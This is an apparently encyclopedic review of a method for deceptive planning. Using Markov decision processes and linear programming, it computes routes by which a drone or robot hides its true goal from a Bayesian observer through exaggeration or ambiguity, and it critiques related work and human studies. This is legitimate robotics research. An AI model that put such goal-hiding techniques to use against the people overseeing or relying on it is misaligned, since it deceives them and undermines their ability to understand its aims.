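# Savas, Verginis and Topcu's method for hiding an agent's goal in a Markov decision process

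## The problem and the model of the observer

Deceptive planning, a branch of artificial intelligence and robotics, studies how an agent can pursue a goal while keeping an observer wrong or unsure about which goal it is. For example, if someone hostile may be watching a delivery drone, the drone is safer when its route does not reveal its destination. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) use this example to introduce their method in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Their observer knows the agent's few possible destinations and tries to guess the real one by watching it move. They wanted to compute a way of moving that reaches the real destination as reliably as possible and misleads the observer as much as possible on the way. The method had to work where actions do not always have the intended result, and to find the best solution overall, not just one that small changes cannot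 improve.

The method plans by solving linear programs that take the observer's guesses as input, so the model of the observer has to come first.

### States, policies and goals

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice. It has a finite set of states S, a starting state s_1, a finite set of actions A, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the drone, a state might be a street corner and an action a choice of street. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that the observer sees. A partial trajectory is the part of that sequence up to step T.

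A few of the states are potential goals. One is the true goal, and the others are decoy goals, which the observer also considers possible. For simplicity, Savas and colleagues make all of these states absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one can never leave. An agent pretending to head for a decoy must therefore turn away before reaching it.

R_max(G) is the highest probability of eventually reaching goal G under any policy. It is below one when every policy risks an accident, such as a gust that carries the drone somewhere it cannot leave. Savas and colleagues require the deceptive policy to reach the true goal with probability R_max, so deception may delay the agent but may not reduce its chance of arriving.

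### Three earlier methods

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) studied robots that move toward one of several objects. They first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple disc. In 67 percent of cases the novices exaggerated, sending the disc toward the wrong goal before turning to the right one. A few drew ambiguous paths that kept both goals plausible until late. Assuming that the robot always moves exactly as planned, Dragan and colleagues then turned deception into the optimization problem of finding the path along which the observer gives the actual goal the least total probability. Their solver starts from the predictable path and bends it a little at a time, so it can stop at a path that no small bend improves even when a very different path would be much better. It also favors smooth curves, which they acknowledge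 can exclude the sharp turns their animator used.

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), studied the problem on maps made of nodes and edges. Their simplest strategy takes the lowest-cost path to a decoy and then continues to the true goal. In tests on 50 problems built from video-game maps, it fooled an automated observer at every checkpoint before the final stretch, where no path can deceive. Its average path cost was 375, against 216 for the direct route. Savas and colleagues describe the work as this one heuristic, which is a little unfair because Masters and Sardina proposed three other strategies. One of these, which discards any step that would make the true goal the single most likely one to the observer, deceived just as consistently with a path cost of 249. Their setting does not include chance, since every move succeeds. Their observer is also naive, meaning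 it does not expect deception, and Savas and colleagues keep that assumption.

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) does include chance. It makes the agent's reward depend on what its adversary believes. In the running example, robbers receive a reward at the bank if the police expect them elsewhere and a penalty if the police have guessed right. The agent's position and the adversary's belief together form the state of a larger MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is the best deception. The weakness is in how the belief is modeled. The police suspect one bank at a time. After each move, they keep that belief with probability 1 − p and otherwise pick at random among the banks the robbers have just moved closer to. Ornik and Topcu wrote this rule by hand, and it doesn't represent degrees of confidence. Their framework allows beliefs that are probability distributions, but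 there are infinitely many of those, and their treatment of MDPs assumes a finite set.

### What the observer expects

Savas and colleagues replace the handwritten rule with an observer who reasons from behavior back to purpose. This observer starts with a prior Pr(G) over the potential goals, typically a uniform one if the two parties meet only once. After a partial trajectory ζ, Bayes' rule gives the observer's prediction:

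Pr(G | ζ) = Pr(ζ | G) Pr(G) / Σ_G′ Pr(ζ | G′) Pr(G′)

The difficult part is Pr(ζ | G), the probability that an agent heading for G would have followed the observed path ζ. A usable model must give inefficient paths some probability. An observer who expected perfect efficiency would assign probability zero to any path with a wasted step, and could not compare the goals once the agent had wasted a step with respect to every one of them.

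The principle of maximum entropy provides that tolerance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They chose the probability distribution over routes that matches the drivers' observed preferences and adds no further assumptions. On a road map, where moves do not fail, routes of equal cost have equal probability, and the probability falls exponentially as cost rises. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data and also used it to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. The model therefore has some grounding in how people travel, but a deceiver needs to know what people think when they watch somebody else travel, which the data do not directly show.

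In the version that Savas and colleagues use, the observer expects an agent heading for G to follow the policy that minimizes

E[ Σ_t γ_o^(t−1) ( c(s_t, a_t) − α H(π(s_t, ·)) ) ]

among the policies that reach G with probability R_max(G). The cost c(s, a) is whatever the observer thinks the agent wants to save, such as distance. H is the entropy of the policy in a state, −Σ_a π(s, a) log π(s, a). It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log |A|, when all actions are equally likely. The weight α therefore fixes how much extra cost the expected agent will accept for the sake of variety. Savas and colleagues call α the efficiency parameter, although a larger α means that the observer expects less efficiency. The observer's discount factor γ_o lies just below one and keeps the infinite sum finite.

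Savas, Verginis and Topcu also assume that the agent knows c and α, and nothing the agent does changes either. They call the assumption about c standard, and it is common in this literature, but the deception depends on it because the agent plans against a fixed observer whose reasoning it can reproduce exactly.

The expected policy has a known form, which Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state as a theorem. It uses a soft value V_G(s) for each state and a value Q_G(s, a) for each action in it:

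Q_G(s, a) = −c(s, a) + γ_o Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) V_G(s′)

V_G(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_G(s, a)/α)

π_G(s, a) = exp((Q_G(s, a) − V_G(s))/α)

For small α, V_G(s) is roughly minus the cost of getting from s to G. An ordinary value function uses only the Q of the best action. The second equation instead uses a softened maximum, which also counts near-best actions and approaches the ordinary maximum as α goes to zero. The computation starts with V_G set to zero at the goal and to a very negative number everywhere else, then applies the first two equations repeatedly until the values settle. It is run once for each potential goal.

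### Why the route drops out

Suppose that moves never fail and that γ_o equals one. Then Q_G(s_t, a_t) is just −c(s_t, a_t) + V_G(s_{t+1}), and the expected policy takes the observed step with probability exp((−c(s_t, a_t) + V_G(s_{t+1}) − V_G(s_t))/α). When one multiplies these probabilities along the trajectory, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the ends survive:

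Pr(ζ | G) = exp((−cost so far + V_G(s_T) − V_G(s_1))/α)

The cost so far is the same number whichever goal the observer has in mind. It therefore appears in every term of Bayes' rule and cancels:

Pr(G | ζ) = exp((V_G(s_T) − V_G(s_1))/α) Pr(G) / Σ_G′ exp((V_G′(s_T) − V_G′(s_1))/α) Pr(G′)

The observer predicts the agent's goal by comparing how far away each goal was at the start with how far away it is now. Dragan and colleagues' earlier observer model has the same form but uses the cost of the lowest-cost path instead of the soft value, and Masters and Sardina's earlier work ranks goals by the same difference in cost. The maximum entropy model adds the adjustable parameter α and a value that takes all routes into account.

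A large practical advantage is that the agent can compute all the predictions before it moves, in a table with one entry per state and goal. It does not need to track the observer's belief as a separate part of the state, as it would have to in Ornik and Topcu's framework.

The drawback is that the observer's prediction doesn't take into account the route the agent took. If the agent goes right up to a decoy and then returns to its starting point, the exponents are all zero and the prediction is back at the prior. A person would probably have ruled out the decoy. Masters and Sardina note that, under their own decoy-first strategy, a human who sees the agent pass through a decoy without stopping knows at once that it was not the goal, while an automated observer of this type stays deceived for much longer.

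The cancellation is exact only under the two conditions above. If moves can fail, Q_G contains the average of V_G over the possible next states instead of its value at the state the agent reached, so the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Savas and colleagues use an approximation from the 2008 taxi paper, which holds when random transitions have little effect on behavior. The transition probabilities are then a factor common to all goals, so they cancel too. In a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues described that treatment as approximate and gave an exact one. An exact prediction is possible here too, by multiplying the action probabilities of π_G along the route, but it would depend on the whole route, and the table could no longer be used.

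The discount factor γ_o also matters because, when it is below one, each intermediate state leaves a remainder of (1 − γ_o)V_G(s), which differs between goals. Savas and colleagues note that γ_o can be arbitrarily close to one. Their experiments use 0.95, which leaves 5 percent of the value at each intermediate state, and these remainders could accumulate over a long route.

### A missing division by α

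The prediction formula above differs from Equation (2) in the paper, which has the exponent V_G(s_T) − V_G(s_1) in both the conference version and the preprint (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021). With V_G as the paper defines it, the exponent should be (V_G(s_T) − V_G(s_1))/α. The paper's formula for the probability of a trajectory also divides the costs by α but not the values, although both are in units of cost. The theorem of Haarnoja and colleagues, which the paper cites, divides both.

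The two versions agree when α is 1, or if one measures costs in units of α from the start, an option the paper mentions for learning the cost function from data. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose there are two goals with equal priors and a cost of 10 per step, the figure in the paper's first simulations. The agent's first step brings it one step closer to the decoy and one step further from the true goal. If we ignore detours, the value for the decoy rises by 10 and the value for the true goal falls by 10. With division by α, the odds in favor of the decoy are e^2, about 7 to 1, when α is 10, and e^10, about 22,000 to 1, when α is 2. Without the division, they are e^20, nearly 500 million to 1, in both cases.

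Savas and colleagues write that predictions even out across the goals as α grows, which fits the divided form but not the printed one. This looks more like a mistake in the write-up than a flaw in the method, but anyone who implements the printed equation will get a different observer.

### When the expected agent never arrives

A large α causes a separate problem. At each step, the expected agent incurs a cost c but receives an entropy bonus of up to α log |A|. If the bonus exceeds the cost, every additional step improves the agent's score, and without a discount its best strategy is to wander forever. The observer would then expect the agent never to reach G, even though G is supposed to be its goal.

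Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, give a condition that prevents this. They study a team that spreads itself over several targets, and their version of the observer model has no discount. Their Proposition 1 states that the observer's problem has a finite optimal solution if

c(s, a) ≥ α log |A(s)|

for every action in every non-goal state from which a goal is reachable, where A(s) is the set of actions available in s (they write β for α). The result presupposes that some policy can reach the targets in the required proportions. The proof is short. The entropy of a choice among |A(s)| actions is at most log |A(s)|, so under the condition no visit to a state can contribute less than zero to the total. The total therefore cannot fall below zero, and wandering never pays. Ziebart and colleagues had already warned of the same trouble in terms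 of routes: with absorbing goals, the sum over all possible routes can fail to converge even when every state carries a negative reward. Longer routes are less probable one by one, but their number can grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

With four actions and a cost of 10 per step, the condition holds for α up to about 7.2. Some of the simulations by Savas and colleagues use those numbers with α at 8, or at 20 and above, where only the discount keeps the values finite. Even with the discount, the expected agent has a reason to delay. On an open grid, the equations then give a state next to the goal a lower value than a state far from it, so moving right up to a goal would make the observer consider that goal somewhat less likely.

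## How the deceptive policy is computed and what is guaranteed

The observer's prediction depends only on the state the agent is in, so the agent can put a price on every state before it sets out. Finding a deceptive policy then becomes an ordinary problem of minimizing cost. Savas and colleagues look for the policy π that solves

minimize E[ Σ_t g(s_t, a_t) ] subject to Pr(π reaches G\*) = R_max(G\*)

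where G\* is the true goal and g is the deception cost, a penalty that depends on the observer's prediction in each state. The agent's own travel costs do not appear, and the cost c in the observer model affects the agent only by shaping the predictions.

### Deception costs

The deception cost has two factors:

g(s, a) = γ_a^(T_min(s)) · f(s, a)

The function f sets the type of deception. It is zero in the potential goals themselves. In all other states, the formula for exaggeration is

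f(s, a) = 1 + Pr(G\* | s) − max_{G ≠ G\*} Pr(G | s)

where Pr(G | s) is the observer's prediction for G when the agent is in s. This cost runs from 0, when the observer is certain of one decoy, to 2, when the observer is certain of the true goal. Only the most likely decoy counts. If the true goal has probability 0.1 and a single decoy has the other 0.9, the cost is 0.2, but if three decoys have 0.3 each, it is 0.8. The agent therefore does best by making one particular wrong answer convincing.

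For ambiguity, the formula adds up the differences between all pairs of goals:

f(s, a) = Σ_G Σ_G′ | Pr(G | s) − Pr(G′ | s) |

This cost is zero when the observer considers all goals equally likely. It treats the true goal and the decoys the same way, so it is as high when the observer is certain of a decoy as when the observer is certain of the true goal.

Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, found this formula hard to use when they trained a neural network to plan deceptive paths by trial and error. The formula penalizes states near each goal, but far from the goals the penalties differ so little that they barely guide learning. They suggest that linear programming still works with the formula because it optimizes the whole path at once. They replaced the formula with one that directly compares the agent's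 distances to the goals.

The other factor in g is the distance discount. T_min(s) is the smallest number of moves the agent needs to reach s from its starting state, and γ_a is a number above zero and at most one. When γ_a is below one, the discount reduces g more for states farther from the start, so long detours are penalized less. The discount depends on the state and not on time, so a state next to the start has the same discount on the agent's first step as on its hundredth.

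### A worked example

In an example map with six states, the agent can go from the start S to the true goal G1 directly, by S–A–G1, or by a feint, S–B–C–G1. The only way to the decoy G2 is S–B–G2. All moves are one-way, never fail and cost 1. The priors are equal, α is 1 and the observer's discount γ_o is 1.

If the agent moves to B, the observer compares how likely that move was under each goal. An agent heading for G2 must move to B, so the probability is 1. An agent heading for G1 can go through A at a cost of 2 or through B at a cost of 3, so the maximum-entropy model gives the move to B a probability of e^−3/(e^−2 + e^−3), or 0.269. By Bayes' rule, the observer's prediction for G1 is 0.269/(1 + 0.269), or 0.212. At A and C, the agent cannot reach the decoy, so the observer is certain of G1.

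| State | Prediction for G1 | Prediction for G2 | Exaggeration cost f | Ambiguity cost f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.212 | 0.788 | 0.424 | 1.152 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A and B are one move from the start, and C is two. Excluding S, which both routes share, the exaggeration cost is 2γ_a for the direct route and 0.424γ_a + 2γ_a² for the feint. The feint has the lower cost when γ_a is below 0.788. At γ_a = 0.7, the cost is 1.28 for the feint and 1.40 for the direct route. At γ_a = 0.9, it is 2.00 for the feint and 1.80 for the direct route. Under the ambiguity formula, the feint has the lower cost only when γ_a is below 0.424, because at B the observer thinks the decoy is much more likely to be the goal, which also raises the ambiguity cost.

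Without a distance discount (γ_a = 1), the feint totals 2.42 and the direct route 2, where lower is better. Each route includes one state that gives the goal away completely, and the feint includes another state that adds a small positive amount. The direct route is therefore preferred, even though only the feint ever misleads the observer. In this example, the feint is preferred only because of the discount, and the observer model doesn't determine γ_a. The designer has to choose it by looking at the behavior it produces. Fatemi and colleagues instead limit the number of steps their agent can take, which is easier to interpret. In one demonstration, they allow it 15, 20, 25 or 30 extra steps in which to deceive.

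### The linear program for deception

A realistic map has far too many routes to compare one by one, and when moves can fail, the agent cannot simply choose a route. Searching over policies directly is also awkward because the expected cost is a complicated function of the probabilities π(s, a). The chance of being in a late state depends on products of many of these probabilities.

A change of variables removes the difficulty. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s over the whole run. The expected total cost is then a plain weighted sum of these numbers. Let S_r be the set of non-goal states from which the agent can still reach at least one potential goal. Savas and colleagues solve

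minimize Σ_{s∈S_r} Σ_a g(s, a) x(s, a)

over all x(s, a) ≥ 0, subject to

Σ_a x(s, a) − Σ_s′ Σ_a P(s′, a, s) x(s′, a) = β_s for every s in S_r

Σ_{s∈S_r} Σ_a P(s, a, G\*) x(s, a) = R_max(G\*)

where β_s is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The flow constraints make the agent leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the run as one entry into s_1. The goal constraint fixes the expected number of entries into the true goal. Since the goal is absorbing, the agent enters it at most once, so this expected number is also the probability of getting there.

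In the example, the constraints leave one free number, the probability q of going to B. An agent that enters B must continue to C, because otherwise it would miss the true goal. At γ_a = 0.7 and without the cost of S, the objective is 1.40(1 − q) + 1.28q, which is smallest at q = 1.

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the classical linear program for MDPs with a goal constraint added. Its restatement imposes the flow constraint on every state, including the goals. The resulting equations have no finite solution because they sum to 0 = 1. Savas and colleagues impose the constraint only on S_r, so flow can leave through the goals.

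The policy follows from the solution by division:

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′)

In states that the agent never visits, the choice does not matter and Savas and colleagues make all actions equally likely.

This policy depends only on the current state. Remembering what it had already shown the observer would not help the agent, because the observer's prediction doesn't depend on the route either. Part of the underlying theory appears in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, where Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) studied agents that must reach several absorbing targets with given probabilities. They proved that if any strategy can achieve those probabilities, even one with unlimited memory, then a memoryless policy can too, and that a solution of the flow equations yields one by the same division. They first had to remove the states from which no target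 is reachable, because the expected number of visits can otherwise be infinite. Savas and colleagues restrict the problem to S_r for the same reason. The 2008 theorem covers only the probabilities of reaching targets, so for costs they rely on Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs.

### Removing needless waiting

The solution may contain unnecessary visits to states. Suppose S had an extra action that kept the agent there. The ambiguity cost at S is zero, so a policy that waits there a thousand times on average would have the same total cost as one that leaves at once, and the solver could return either.

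Savas and colleagues therefore solve another linear program. Let v\* be the lowest total deception cost found so far. The new program keeps the flow and goal constraints, adds the requirement that

Σ_{s∈S_r} Σ_a g(s, a) x(s, a) = v\*

and minimizes the expected number of visits, Σ_s Σ_a x(s, a). The result is the quickest of the equally deceptive policies. In the example at the exact tie, where γ_a is about 0.788, it selects the direct route, which takes two moves instead of three.

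Idle waiting is mainly a problem for ambiguity. When moves never fail, the exaggeration cost is never exactly zero in states from which the agent can still reach the true goal, because the observer gives that goal some probability there. The cost can still be small enough for a solver to treat it as zero. Fatemi and colleagues, whose agent learns from rewards, handled a similar problem by rewarding deception only on the agent's first visit to a state.

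### An observer who expects very little efficiency

Savas and colleagues remark that all goals become equally likely as α grows without limit, and conclude that an observer who expects no efficiency cannot be misled. The remark can hold only if the priors are equal, because the prediction at the start of the run equals the prior, whatever the value of α.

The example is an exception even with equal priors. With the division by α restored in the prediction formula, an agent heading for G1 moves to B with probability e^(−3/α)/(e^(−2/α) + e^(−3/α)). As α grows, that probability tends to 1/2, while an agent heading for G2 always moves to B, so the observer's prediction for G2 at B tends to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. At A and C the observer is certain of G1 for every α.

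Counting routes gives the same answer. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives exact algorithms for the maximum-entropy model that sum a weight over all possible paths, where each weight is exponential in the path's reward. Dividing the costs by a very large α brings every weight close to one, so the sum roughly counts the paths. One of the two routes to G1 passes through B, and so does the only route to G2. An observer who ignores costs can therefore still learn about the agent's goal from which routes are open.

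The agent can exploit this by feinting. When the prediction for G2 at B is 2/3, the exaggeration cost there is also 2/3, and the feint is better than the direct route whenever γ_a is below 2/3. At γ_a = 0.6, the feint has a cost of 1.12 and the direct route 1.20, however large α becomes. The printed formula, which omits the division, departs even further from the remark because it makes the prediction for G2 at B tend to 1.

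The remark is a better approximation on an open grid, where no single step rules out a goal. But on a map with loops, taking the limit also leads to the endless wandering that Chen and colleagues' condition is meant to exclude.

### What is guaranteed

Given the costs g, the policy is globally optimal. The objective is linear and the flow and goal constraints define a convex set, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Dragan and colleagues' path-bending method does not guarantee a global optimum. The policy also reaches the true goal with the highest possible probability, because the goal constraint requires it.

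Existing algorithms can solve the linear program in time polynomial in its size. The program has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state in S_r, and the goal constraint. Designers can add other linear constraints, such as a limit on expected fuel use, without changing the method.

An optimal deterministic policy always exists. R_max is the largest value that the left side of the goal constraint can take, so the constraint restricts solutions to a face of the set of possible visit counts. The corners of that face correspond to policies with one fixed action per state. The deception therefore depends entirely on the observer not knowing how the agent plans, and the agent does not need to act randomly.

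These guarantees require the agent to know the transition probabilities exactly. Fatemi and colleagues criticize this requirement and add that the method's policies do not carry over to new problems, so even a small change to the map can require a new solution. Their own policies, trained on six small maps, work on larger maps not used in training. But their agent is only rewarded for arriving and penalized for being late, so it is not guaranteed to reach the goal as reliably as possible.

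### What is not guaranteed

The optimal value v\* does not directly measure an observer's mistakes. A cost of 1.28 instead of 1.40 does not show how often or for how long a person would guess wrong. Savas and colleagues do not prove a bound on a real observer's error or look for a policy that performs well against the worst of several possible observers. When moves can fail, g depends on the approximate prediction formula, so the policy is optimal only for that approximation.

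There is also no guarantee if the agent is wrong about c or α. Suppose that γ_a is 0.7 and the observer believes, perhaps because of traffic, that the move from S to A costs 3. The observer then expects an agent heading for G1 to prefer the route through B, and the prediction for G1 at B rises from 0.212 to 0.422. An agent that still thinks the observer assigns a cost of 1 to every move will choose the feint, expecting it to cost 1.28. It actually costs 1.57, more than the direct route's 1.40.

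A wrong value of α can also lead the agent to make the wrong choice. At γ_a = 0.75, the feint is the better choice against an observer with α = 1, but not against one with α above about 1.44.

Savas and colleagues leave the sensitivity of their strategies to such errors for future work. Because the objective is linear, a crude bound is easy to derive. If f is off by at most ε in every state, the true cost of the computed policy exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most ε times the sum of the expected numbers of steps under the computed policy and the best policy. Using this bound requires a value for ε, which can only come from research on how the intended observers judge movement.

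### Hiding a secret from an informed observer

*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) studies opacity against an observer that knows both the MDP and the agent's policy but sees the states only through imperfect sensors. The agent has a secret, such as whether it ended up in a particular set of states. It tries to maximize the conditional entropy of the secret given the observations, which is the observer's average remaining uncertainty, while earning at least a required amount of reward. This is closer to ambiguity than to exaggeration, because the agent tries to leave the observer unsure rather than confident of something false.

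Conditional entropy has a known relation to guessing, which the deception cost lacks. Shi and colleagues cite Fano's inequality in the form

P_E ≥ (H(X | Y) − 1) / log(|X| − 1)

where P_E is the probability that the observer guesses wrong, H(X | Y) is the conditional entropy of the secret X given the observations Y, and |X| is the number of values the secret can take. For a yes-or-no secret, which is their main case, this version is useless. The entropy is at most one bit, so the numerator is never positive, and the denominator is log 1, which is zero. The full form of the inequality still works. With half a bit of remaining uncertainty, for example, even the best possible guesser must be wrong at least 11 percent of the time.

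This makes the optimization problem much harder. How much an observation reveals depends on how often the agent's own policy would produce it, so uncertainty is not a sum of fixed amounts for each state, and linear programming no longer applies. Shi and colleagues use a gradient method that finds a locally optimal policy.

A policy with memory can also preserve more uncertainty than a memoryless one. In one of their examples, the agent has two steps and can wait or leave. If it leaves, it moves at random to one of two final states, one of which is the secret, and a sensor there detects it half the time. If the agent waits exactly once and then leaves, the sensor has only one chance to detect it, and 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain. A memoryless policy cannot guarantee this, and by their formula it preserves at most about 0.41 bits.

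## Simulations and experiments with people

Savas and colleagues vary the efficiency parameter α and the distance discount γ_a on a small map, test exaggerated routes on people, and then plan a drive through Manhattan.

### Routes on a grid

The map is a grid with obstacles, one true goal and one decoy. The agent can move right, left, up or down, and every move succeeds. The observer model uses a cost of 10 per step and a discount γ_o of 0.95.

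| Deception | α | γ_a | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 1 or less | 1 | Avoids the squares on the shortest routes to the true goal |
| Exaggeration | 5 and 6 | 1 | Passes closer to the decoy |
| Exaggeration | 6 | 0.8 | Goes to the decoy first, then to the true goal |
| Exaggeration | 20 or more | 1 | Shortest route |
| Ambiguity | 1 or less | 1 | Stays at equal horizontal distance from both goals for as long as a shortest route allows |
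| Ambiguity | 8 | 1 | Keeps the distances equal for longer |
| Ambiguity | 8 | 0.8 and 0.7 | Keeps them equal for longer still |
| Ambiguity | 20 or more | 1 | Shortest route |

The deception cost explains the exaggerated routes. With a single decoy, it is twice the observer's prediction for the true goal. When α is 1, a step toward the decoy and away from the true goal can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^20, so a small detour is enough to convince the observer. When α is 6, the same step shifts the odds by a factor of 28 at most, so the agent has to go closer to the decoy. It reaches the decoy only when γ_a is lowered to 0.8, which sufficiently reduces the cost of the distant squares. It then follows the same route as Masters and Sardina's decoy-first strategy.

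Savas and colleagues explain the shortest routes at α ≥ 20 by saying that nobody can mislead an observer who expects no efficiency. This would follow if the prediction stayed near one half everywhere, because every square would then have an exaggeration cost of about 1 and the route with the fewest squares would have the lowest total cost.

The direct route has another possible explanation. The runs at α = 8 and at α = 20 or more rely on the discount, because α exceeds Chen and colleagues' limit of 10/ln 4, or about 7.2. In that range, the modeled observer may lose confidence in the true goal as the agent walks straight toward it, which would also make the direct route attractive. The routes alone do not show which explanation is right. This uncertainty matters less for the ambiguous routes at α = 8, because an agent that stays equally far from both goals keeps the two predictions about equal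 in either case.

### People watching an agent with two possible goals

Savas and colleagues recruited people for their two user studies through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They tested only exaggeration because Dragan and colleagues had found it more deceptive than ambiguity. In that experiment, 313 people watched part of a disc's path and guessed where it was going. Exaggerated paths misled them most, followed by ambiguous paths and then by paths that switched back and forth between the goals.

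The first of the new studies used a 9×9 grid with obstacles and two goals. It compared four routes: one from the linear program, one from the decoy-first strategy, one from Dragan and colleagues' gradient method, and the shortest path. Each participant saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of one route, guessed the goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The study had 320 participants, 20 for each of the 16 combinations of route and percentage.

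Savas and colleagues expected their own method and the decoy-first strategy to mislead people more than the shortest path and the gradient method would, and both did, with p < 0.001 for every pairwise comparison. Their method caused wrong guesses about 10 times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the gradient method. The routes from their method and the decoy-first strategy still misled people at the halfway point, while the gradient method's route revealed the true goal after the first quarter.

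The tenfold figure is not very precise. Even if the new method fooled all 80 people who saw its route, a ratio of ten would mean that only 8 of the 80 who saw the shortest path guessed wrong, so a few different answers would change the ratio considerably. The comparison with the gradient method is more informative because that method was also designed to deceive. It supports the argument for global optimization, at least on a map where obstacles make it hard to improve a path by bending it slightly. But the decoy-first strategy also did well, even though it does not optimize the observer's predictions, and Savas and colleagues report no advantage for their method over it in this study.

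The reported statistics do not match the study's design. Savas and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ between groups by more than chance would explain. For wrong guesses, they report F(2, 228) = 27.344 for the algorithm, F(3, 228) = 59.817 for the segment and F(6, 228) = 4.949 for their interaction. The first number in each bracket depends on the number of algorithms and segments, and the second is the number of participants minus the number of conditions. The study had four algorithms, four segments and 320 participants, which should give F(3, 304), F(3, 304) and F(9, 304). The reported numbers fit a design with three algorithms, four segments and 240 participants. The preprint has the same figures.

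These F values are therefore not evidence for the study as described until someone reanalyzes the responses. The pairwise comparisons may still be correct, but the paper gives only their p-values, so readers cannot check them the same way.

The paper also does not give the α used for the deceptive routes, a setting that matters for repeating the work. It does give the settings for the shortest path (a cost of 1 per step, α = 20 and both discounts at 0.95). Without the α for the deceptive routes, it is unclear what kind of observer they were designed to fool.

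### Four possible goals

The second study used a map with four possible goals and compared the linear program, the decoy-first strategy and the gradient method. There were again four points along the route and 20 people per condition, for a total of 240. Participants also named the goal they considered second most likely, and a third measure of deception counted them as deceived only if both guesses were wrong. Someone choosing at random among the four goals would get the first guess wrong 75 percent of the time and both guesses wrong 50 percent of the time.

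Savas and colleagues predicted that their method would outperform both the decoy-first strategy and the gradient method. It outperformed the decoy-first strategy on all three measures (p < 0.001 for each). It outperformed the gradient method only on the measure that required both guesses to be wrong (p < 0.001), with no significant difference in wrong first guesses or in confidence.

The new method's win over the decoy-first strategy is weak evidence for the value of planning with predictions. The decoy-first strategy picks the decoy closest to the true goal, and on this map its route was identical to the shortest path, so the comparison shows only that the new method deceives people more than an agent that makes no detour. A decoy-first agent that chose a more distant decoy might have done much better.

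Many people who saw the gradient method's route guessed wrong at first but named the true goal second, whereas counting second guesses changed the new method's result only slightly. This difference would matter if an adversary could guard two places, but the study gives no clear reason to prefer the new method if the adversary can guard only one. A null result with about 80 people per algorithm does not prove that the methods are equally good, but it leaves half of the original hypothesis unsupported on the most direct measure.

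Every move succeeded in both studies, so people never judged an agent whose actions could fail, although handling uncertain outcomes is the method's main advance over the two rivals. They did not judge the method's ambiguous routes either. More recent work has not tested these cases with people. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, describe a planner that looks only a few moves ahead and replans as it goes, so it can adapt when goals or obstacles move. They tested it in simulation, with moves that always succeed, and list experiments with human subjects as future work.

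### Random travel times in Manhattan

The one experiment with uncertain outcomes is a simulated drive through Manhattan. Savas and colleagues used the road network and real speed data published by Uber, and assumed that speeds follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice in transportation research. They divided time into half-minute steps and defined each state as a place together with an elapsed time. Driving along a street leads to the next place at one of several possible times, each with its own probability.

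Because the state includes time, a deadline can be written as another linear constraint. The program requires a probability of at least 0.8 of reaching the true goal within 30 or 40 minutes, instead of the highest possible probability of reaching it. There is one decoy, the cost is 5 per step, α and γ_a are 1, and γ_o is again 0.95. These values easily satisfy the finiteness condition, so the doubts about the grid runs with large α do not apply here.

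With a 30-minute limit, the agent takes a shortest route, because a feint would make it late too often. Savas and colleagues report in the preprint that with 40 minutes, it crosses to the left side of the network and appears to head for the decoy before turning to the true goal. The example shows that the linear program can balance deception against the risk of being late on a real road map, which none of the three earlier methods was designed to do.

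In the Manhattan example, however, chance affects only how long each street takes, not where the car ends up. A drone that a gust can carry to the wrong place, or a robot whose grip sometimes fails, would be a harder test, because the observer would have to distinguish accidents from intentions. The approximate prediction formula would also be less reliable in such cases. Savas and colleagues illustrate the Manhattan result with two routes, but they do not measure how deceptive either one is or show them to participants.

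### Guessing where a team is going

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with human observers, including a test of ambiguity. The observer has to guess how a team will divide itself among several goals. On a 10×10 grid with three goals, the team splits evenly either between the first and second goals or between the second and third. The text and figure caption disagree about which plan is the true one. As in the user studies by Savas and colleagues, moves always succeed.

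Chen and colleagues also model deception differently, by comparing the probabilities of whole paths under the team's policy with their probabilities under the policies the observer expects. To exaggerate, the team makes its paths more typical of the decoy plan than of the true one. To be ambiguous, it keeps its paths reasonably typical of both. In the experiment, the team stayed ambiguous for five steps and then headed for its real goals. The study therefore does not test the deception cost used by Savas and colleagues, but it tests routes planned against a similar maximum-entropy observer, with a cost of 10 and an efficiency parameter of 6.

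Chen and colleagues recruited 320 people through the online platform Prolific and kept 317 after three withdrew their consent. Each participant saw five sample paths from one of four policies: honest movement toward the true plan, honest movement toward the decoy plan, exaggeration or ambiguity. Half of the participants knew beforehand that the study was about deception, and the others learned this only afterwards, so there were eight conditions. Each person gave an answer after steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

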